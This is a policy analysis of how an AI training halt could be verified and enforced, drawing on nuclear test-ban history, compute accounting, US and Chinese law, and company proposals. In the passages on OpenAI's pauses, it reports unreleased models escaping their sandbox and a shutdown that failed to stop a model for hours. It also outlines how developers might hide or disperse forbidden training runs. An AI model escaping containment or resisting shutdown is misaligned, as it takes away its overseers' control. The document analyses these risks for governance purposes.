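Barnett and colleagues rated 35 ways to restrict or monitor AI. They gave 15 a high rating, meaning no technological hurdles, and 12 a medium rating, meaning that real-world use would take significant effort. The other eight, which lacked even working prototypes, got a low rating.

Most methods for finding and counting chips did well, but moving AI chips into a few declared data centres and deciding which sites need monitoring got only medium ratings. The methods that would reveal or control what individual chips compute did worst. Software monitoring, hardware controls, automated auditors and the monitoring of consumer computers all got low ratings.

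The high rating for controls on a whole data centre may be too generous, because the category includes both kill switches and attempts to identify a workload from external measurements. Cutting the power to a building is simple, but working out from its power use whether someone is training a forbidden model there seems much harder.

These were preliminary estimates, and some may already be out of date. The Future of Life Institute's prototype of shutdown controls for chips advances one of the low-rated methods, but the controls still have to withstand a government that owns the chips and wants to defeat them. Scher and colleagues expected inspectors to need continuing physical access at first, because methods for checking chips remotely were at an early stage.

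A useful trial would follow the example of the Nevada tunnel and include deliberate cheating. One team could hide a run of 10²² FLOP among ordinary customer work while another tried to find it. At $3 an hour per chip, the hidden run would cost only about $20,000, so researchers could repeat the trial many times, hiding the run in different ways. The international seismic trials of the 1980s and 1990s were far more expensive to arrange. A failure to find the run would be informative, though success at 10²² FLOP would not prove that the method works at every scale.

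### Dispersed training

A developer could also split a run among many small sites. At the speed assumed above, 63 clusters of 16 chips would reach 10²⁴ FLOP in about a month. The clusters would cost around $31 million in total, and each would use only about 22 kilowatts. Each cluster would be too small to be monitored under the draft, even though the combined run would exceed the draft's limit.

The clusters would have to exchange model updates over ordinary network connections, which are much slower than those inside a data centre. Developers can reduce the traffic by having each cluster train separately and combining the results occasionally. Even if this halved the speed, a one-month run would take only two months. Investigators would probably need purchase records, network data or an informant to discover the run.

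Dispersal, like muffling, makes a violation harder to detect without making it smaller, and it gets more difficult as the violation grows. To finish a run of 10²⁶ FLOP in a month, a developer would need more than 6,000 such clusters, even if dispersal didn't slow the training. That many sites and purchases would be hard to hide. A limit of 10²⁴ FLOP is easier to evade this way than a higher one.

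### Reinforcement learning after the first stage

Developers now do much of their work on a model after the first stage of training. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts many tasks, such as writing a program, and another program scores the results. The developers then adjust the weights to make successful behaviour more likely. Generating the attempts is inference, so most of the computing can look like running the model for customers. A monitor that looked only for the usual signs of training could miss much of this work.

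The developer also starts from a capable model, so a fairly small amount of extra training may add a lot of ability. MIRI has proposed a separate limit of 10²³ FLOP for post-training, which a thousand chips would reach in about three days. To enforce that limit, inspectors would have to know which model a developer started with and how much training that model had already received.

Barnett and colleagues treat training, post-training and inference as three activities that governments may have to restrict separately. If a dangerous model already exists, a cap on new training runs does not stop anyone from using it. Scher and colleagues would prefer to stop before such a model exists because controls on inference would be more invasive. They acknowledge that their plan relies heavily on AI progress continuing to need large amounts of computing. They saw an early sign of change in OpenAI's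 o-series models, which perform better when they compute for longer before answering.

### Better algorithms

The draft treaty's limits would also become less effective over time. If better algorithms keep cutting the computing needed to train a given model by two-thirds a year, a model that takes 10²⁴ FLOP today would take 10²² in a little over four years. Developers could then train it without approval in 18 days on a cluster of 16 chips.

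Progress might also come suddenly. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, reduced the computing needed by a factor of about seven. Test-ban monitors don't face this problem, because a one-kiloton explosion releases the same energy every year while their instruments improve. The National Research Council found that nearby stations had made monitoring up to ten times more sensitive in many continental areas. AI monitors would have to improve quickly just to keep detecting the same level of danger.

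Scher and colleagues therefore want to restrict research on better algorithms as well as training, and to let the parties change the limits. They think only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for this research, so governments could monitor them through interviews, intelligence and whistleblowers. That might reveal a large secret project, but a few researchers with a good idea would leave little evidence. Monitoring people will also help less as AI systems do more of the research.

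### Few factories and large sites

Supporters of a halt have a good reply to some of these problems because advanced chips are hard to make. Barnett and colleagues describe a plan to stop making new AI chips altogether. They write that production is concentrated in dozens of highly advanced factories, which are expensive and fragile. Satellite images and electricity records could confirm that a factory had shut down, so rivals could verify compliance without knowing what any chip computes.

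A halt to chip production is the AI measure that most resembles a nuclear test ban, because any activity at a chip factory would be a sign of a violation. But it would also stop the supply of chips for harmless uses, and it would not affect chips already in data centres. In 2025 Barnett and colleagues cited a forecast that AI computing power would grow tenfold in two years, so each year of delay would leave more existing chips to monitor.

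Factory records would also make it easier to keep a register of new chips, but the register would have to be extremely accurate to enforce the draft's limit. If a country had a million AI chips, losing track of 0.1 per cent would leave a thousand unaccounted for, enough for a forbidden run every month. Older chips are a bigger problem because many changed hands before anyone kept a register. Scher and colleagues do not think voluntary declarations would be enough, since Washington and Beijing would each assume that the other was hiding chips. The researchers would combine sales records with intelligence, power data, inspections and whistleblower reports.

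Completing a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP in a month would take about 100,000 chips and 140 megawatts, and a government would struggle to hide the construction and power supply for a site that large. Other governments would therefore have a fairly good chance of finding an undeclared site from outside evidence. At a declared site, which has a legitimate reason to use that much power, they would still need inspectors or reliable checks on the chips to detect a training run.

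Governments could choose a limit that they are able to monitor. Distant seismic stations could easily monitor the 1974 treaty's cap of 150 kilotons, although exact yields were disputed, whereas a ban on every explosion requires much more sensitive instruments. A cap of 10²⁶ FLOP would likewise be easier to enforce against secret sites than one of 10²⁴. But if algorithms kept improving at the estimated rate, in just over four years developers could use 10²⁴ FLOP to train a model as capable as one that takes 10²⁶ today. The higher cap would give governments some time to develop better checks, but it could not support a halt lasting decades unless algorithmic progress slowed.

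The more harm a missed violation could do, the more reliable the checks must be. The Office of Technology Assessment argued that nobody can call a test-ban treaty verifiable without judging how much risk is acceptable. A small hidden nuclear test would probably give a country only a modest advantage. But if MIRI is right about superintelligence, a single hidden training run could be catastrophic, so checks that caught nine violations in ten would not be good enough. A government that mainly wanted to slow an arms race might accept such checks.

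## Who could stop AI training and what a stop would cost

If inspectors found a forbidden training run, someone would still have to stop it. None of the three Cold War arrangements could stop a nuclear test or a naval operation. When the superpowers stopped testing, each leader told his own government's staff not to carry out the next test.

### Six parts of a halt

An AI halt would need a trigger, a body with authority to order it, and a way to send the order to the people who run the machines. It would also need a technical means of stopping the work, a way to confirm to the other side that it has stopped, and terms for restarting.

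| Part | Closest Cold War model | AI in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | The 1971 list of nuclear incidents that required a message | A company's own judgement after an accident |
| Authority | Leaders who controlled their own test programmes; Congress in 1992 | Company executives; governments have some control over releases |
| Order to operators | A chain of command | Company staff, and sometimes a separate data centre owner |
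| Technical means | None needed | Company shutdown systems; cutting the power |
| Confirmation | Seismic stations in other countries | Outside evaluators, where a company admits them |
| Terms for restarting | 90 days' notice under the 1963 treaty | Each company's own decision |

The Cold War cases include events that required governments to communicate or allowed them to resume testing, but none that obliged a government to stop. The 1971 agreement required the two governments only to notify each other. The American law of 1992 would have let the United States resume testing after September 1996 if another country tested.

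Countries could stop nuclear tests without special technology because they only had to not fire the bombs, whereas an AI training run continues until somebody interrupts it.

Scher and colleagues propose an Executive Council whose first members would be the United States and China. They would keep the council small so that it could change the rules quickly, and would add other powerful states later. The test-ban treaty's council would vote on inspections but could not order a test to stop.

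### OpenAI's two pauses

A company, OpenAI, has come closest to rehearsing a halt. It paused frontier training in August 2026 after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, a closed environment for testing (Heath, *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, 2026). The company paused training again in September after another escape. Kahn reported in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* (2026) that the security improvements made between the two pauses were insufficient.

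The second pause covered training, evaluation and any use of the newest models with tools. ChatGPT and OpenAI's service for developers kept running, according to *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026) in the Chinese newspaper 北京商报. OpenAI said it would abandon the training run in which the escape happened and start a new one with more safety measures.

OpenAI set its own trigger for stopping, had the authority to stop and gave the orders itself. But its automatic shutdown failed, and the model kept running for about two and a half hours after the alarm, according to Forkast's *OpenAI Paused RL Training After a Model Found the Internet* (2026). The Chinese government would have had little beyond OpenAI's word that training had stopped. OpenAI also decided for itself when to resume after August, and the September escape suggests it resumed too early.

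The pauses help the case for a halt in one way, by showing that a developer can stop training and still serve its customers.

### Chips that belong to companies

A government that wants to stop a training run may have to deal with two companies, because developers often rent their chips, whereas a navy can turn a ship round by giving an order to its captain. The developer knows which job is forbidden but might delay or object. The data centre's owner can cut off the chips but may not know what each customer is computing.

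A data center running a forbidden training run may also serve many other users. *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) describes a site in Inner Mongolia whose servers suit both training and inference, and which probably has a wide range of users. Cutting power to the site would stop all the lawful work there along with a forbidden run.

Governments do stop private machines, so private ownership is still a weaker objection than it first appears. After a second Boeing 737 MAX crashed in March 2019, China's aviation regulator grounded the model within a day, and the American regulator followed two days later. The American grounding lasted 20 months, until Boeing had changed the software and regulators had approved new pilot training. The grounding had a trigger, a legal authority, a clear order and terms for restarting, and anyone at an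 airport could confirm it.

Aviation regulators had decades of law behind them, though, and an airline could not have gained a lasting advantage by flying in secret. President Harry Truman's 1952 seizure of most American steel mills is a better Cold War warning. He seized them to keep a strike from interrupting production during the Korean War, and the Supreme Court ruled against him in less than two months because Congress had not given him the power.

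### What governments can order now

An American president who ordered a company to stop training would face the same objection unless a statute authorized the order. The International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 lets presidents block transactions that involve foreign interests once they have declared an emergency over a threat from abroad. It applies much more readily to a Chinese firm renting American chips than to an American firm training in Texas. In 2023 Joe Biden issued an order under the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law, that required developers to report training runs above 10²⁶ FLOP. It did not require them to stop, and Trump revoked it in January 2025.

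The federal government has more influence over releases. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) says that a bill requiring approval before a company releases an advanced model would in effect formalise what the Trump administration already does. The White House has also given frontier developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors. But a rule about releases applies too late to prevent an accident like the escape that led to the August pause, because that model had not been released.

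State governments can sue AI companies. California's attorney general sued OpenAI on 16 November, alleging that the company had lost control of autonomous agents at least 80 times in testing, according to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026). A judge might eventually order changes, but a lawsuit is too slow for an emergency.

China's 2023 rules on generative AI let regulators suspend a public service that breaks them. The rules exempt research and development not offered to the public, so on paper they have much the same gap. The gap probably matters less in practice. In November 2020 Chinese authorities stopped the financial company Ant Group's share sale, which was set to be the largest in history, two days before trading was due to begin. An order from the leadership to stop training would probably take effect quickly too.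 Washington would have difficulty confirming that the order was real and that every company had obeyed.

### What three American bills would add

Hashim and colleagues count three serious bills on frontier AI before Congress, none of which has become law. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up tests for advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones.

Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive of the bills and sets no binding federal safety standards. An earlier version, which Jay Obernolte introduced in July, relied on audits, incident reports and duties that grew with the developer's size, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Only Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before release.

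The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, comes closest to giving the government the power to halt AI training. It would place government evaluators inside AI companies and let the government limit how fast capabilities grow, which would affect models still in training. Most of its measures would not take effect until 18 months after it became law.

A new law could also make it legally harder than it is today for the government to block a dangerous model. Hashim (2026) says in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* that a draft bill Anthropic circulated to lawmakers would arguably do this.

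If Congress passed one of the three stronger bills, the United States would have much of the domestic half of an Off Switch. American negotiators would also have something to offer, since a president cannot credibly promise Beijing a halt that American courts might overturn.

### What the leader and the follower would lose

INCSEA cost neither navy a ship. A halt would cost both countries progress and income, and the amounts would differ greatly.

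Cottier and Bye of the research group Epoch AI used satellite images of cooling equipment to estimate the capacity of the site in Inner Mongolia, Huawei's Horinger campus. They put it at 81,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90 per cent range from 36,000 to 141,000. The campus is probably one of China's largest AI data centres. Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest in the world, has about 14 times as much capacity, or roughly 1.1 million H100-equivalents.

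The next table again assumes that each H100-equivalent averages 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second and that a whole site works on one run. The last row uses the earlier price of $3 an hour per chip.

| | Colossus 2 | Horinger |
|---|---|---|
| Run of 10²⁴ FLOP | 37 minutes | 9 hours |
| Run of 10²⁶ FLOP | 2.6 days | 36 days |
| Run of 10²⁷ FLOP | 26 days | 357 days |
| Rental value of the chips | $82 million a day | $6 million a day |

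A cap of 10²⁷ FLOP would restrict Colossus 2 every month but would hardly affect Horinger. MIRI's cap of 10²⁴ would stop serious training at both. The two governments could therefore agree that training should have a limit but disagree about what it should be.

Wider figures also suggest a gap between the two countries, which two sites alone could not establish. Huawei had sold about 907,000 of its Ascend 910C chips by the end of March 2026. At Cottier and Bye's rate of 0.76 H100-equivalents per chip, these total about 690,000 H100-equivalents, well short of Colossus 2 alone. This total excludes older Huawei chips and the Nvidia chips that Chinese companies own or rent. Somala and Bye (2026) estimate in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* that Huawei will produce roughly 1/25 as much total computing power as Nvidia.

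Whether the United States or China lost more from a halt would depend on its terms. If governments stopped training but allowed inference, American companies would still have far more chips than Chinese companies for serving customers. If they also banned research on better algorithms, China might lose more, because efficient algorithms are its main way to make up for having fewer chips.

Whether a government would accept a halt depends as much on its expectations as on its present capacity. Cottier and Bye expect Horinger to stay far behind Colossus 2 until at least 2028. Ahmed (2026) reports in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that Chinese models could trail their competitors by up to nine months. A Chinese leader who believed these forecasts might welcome a halt because the gap would otherwise widen, and an American president might refuse one for the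 same reason. If Beijing expected to catch up soon, their positions would probably reverse.

Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. They expected the next closest developer to catch up in perhaps a couple of years if both countries stopped but did not enforce the halt elsewhere. In that case, the sacrifice by both countries would achieve only a delay.

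Rivals have sometimes accepted a limit that fixed one side's lead. Under the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, Japan agreed to three tons of battleships for every five that Britain and the United States each had. The treaty saved all three a great deal of money and lasted until the end of 1936, when Japan left because it no longer accepted the lower ratio. An unequal halt on AI might also last for years without being permanent.

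A halt might also cost less than the table implies. Owners of idle training chips could rent them out for inference, if inspectors could tell inference from training. Altman and Brockman say OpenAI paused in September "at a real competitive cost", which suggests that at least one developer will accept some loss after a serious enough scare.

### Models that remain after training stops

A halt to training would leave existing models in place, as a ban on nuclear tests did with existing warheads. Unlike a warhead, a model whose weights are public can be copied and run by anyone with suitable computers, so no government can recall every copy.

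Barnett and colleagues treat limits on release as part of a halt. Two of their methods face no technical obstacles: restricting open release, and giving selected users access to a model but not to its weights. Two others might limit the damage from a leak: models that run only on particular hardware, and models that nobody can retrain for dangerous purposes. Neither of these had a working prototype when Barnett and colleagues wrote in 2025.

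Barnett and colleagues also consider a plan for governments that act only after serious harm. Officials would first deal with the emergency, then either shut chips off or allow only approved work on them. The plan would exempt personal computers unless advanced models had already spread widely or needed very little computing power. Barnett and colleagues warn that controlling dangerous AI after release would be much more invasive and might not be possible.

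A halt cannot recall models that are already public, but this objection counts more against a late halt than an early one. If every public model is still fairly safe, stopping new training prevents the irreversible release of a dangerous one. Existing models could still improve through post-training, but doing much of it, or running the largest models at scale, would take many chips. This argument fails if a dangerous model is already public, and governments might not know that until someone had misused it.

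### Limits the companies propose for themselves

On 22 November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed a trigger that rival developers could share. Companies would agree on limits to a model's ability and would not pass the first until they could monitor AI behaviour well enough. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and president, Greg Brockman, backed the idea on 30 November in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They want limits on "how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people", which could loosen as safety methods and human abilities improve.

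Their suggested measure is perplexity, which describes how well a model predicts text after pretraining, the first stage of training. The model gives a probability to each possible next fragment of text. Researchers take the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the fragment that actually came next, and average this over a long text. The result is called the loss. With natural logarithms:

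perplexity = e^loss

OpenAI's GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 on the company's own code, according to The Rupture Brief. That is a perplexity of 2.7, which means the model was as uncertain as if it were choosing among 2.7 equally likely fragments. Newer models began solving open mathematical problems at a loss of about 0.76, a perplexity of 2.1. Pachocki expects the next new abilities to appear at a loss between 0.70 and 0.68.

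A FLOP limit would weaken as algorithms improve, but a limit on loss would not, because loss measures what the training achieved. A commentator whom Mowshowitz quotes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) prefers loss to compute for this reason, though he doubts that it is exactly the right measure.

The proposal includes a possible trigger and terms for continuing. But as Constantin noted in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026), Altman and Brockman do not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that cheated. The proposal resembles the 1958 nuclear test moratorium, which also had no inspectors or agreed definitions.

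#### Kaplan's objections

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published Anthropic's loss figures and said he was eager to work on shared measures, but objected to using loss as the basis for a limit.

Each company measures loss on its own private code, so a loss of 0.76 at OpenAI is not equivalent to 0.76 at Anthropic. Loss also leaves out the effects of reinforcement learning, which comes after pretraining. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 both had a loss of about 0.904, but they score 127 and 142.5 on one index of ability. The later o3, with roughly the same loss, scores 149 (Lorica 2026, *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*).

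Kaplan's third concern is that developers who could not exceed a limit on pretraining would put more effort into reinforcement learning, which he warns "may be a more dangerous path". They could also use the waiting time to find better training methods.

These objections are strong against a limit based on loss alone. Pachocki's plan allows for other measurements, as Kaplan acknowledges. A second limit on ability after reinforcement learning would cover much of what loss misses. An outside body could make the scores comparable by testing every company's models on the same secret text, although the companies would have to give it access to unreleased models.

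#### Outside evaluators

Kaplan suggests having evaluators work inside the companies. Anthropic plans to admit evaluators from several organisations and give them access comparable to that of its own risk teams, according to its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. They would also check figures on how the company divides its computing power, which could help confirm that training had stopped while customer services continued.

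In an early attempt at outside assessment, the evaluation group METR studied how far AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. METR could share its main conclusions freely, but its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. Members of the test-ban organisation, by contrast, receive the raw recordings from Vienna. A Chinese official asked to trust an American halt would want similar access, and American companies would have even more reason to refuse it.

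### Treaties and the speed of AI

Seismologists spent 20 years designing and testing a monitoring network before diplomats finished the test-ban treaty, but AI negotiators would have far less time. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) calculates that the pretraining loss of OpenAI's models fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since February 2026, seven times faster.

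OpenAI would have needed almost three years to lower the loss from 0.76 to 0.70 at the old rate, but would need less than five months at the new one. At the new rate, the loss would fall by about 0.23 in the 18 months before most of the SAFE AI Act took effect, as much as it fell between GPT-3.5 and the models that began solving open mathematical problems. This rate may not last, because some text is impossible to predict, so the loss cannot keep falling forever. Even so, negotiators could not count on a definition of dangerous AI staying accurate throughout a normal treaty negotiation.

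A halt would reduce this problem once it began, because the technology would change more slowly while governments improved their checks. Governments and companies can also stop quickly when they already have the authority. The superpowers began their 1958 test moratorium ten weeks after Eisenhower's offer, and OpenAI announced its September pause five days after the escape. It would take longer to pass laws that let officials order a private company to stop, and to set up inspections that convince a rival it has stopped. Washington could start on the laws without waiting for Beijing.
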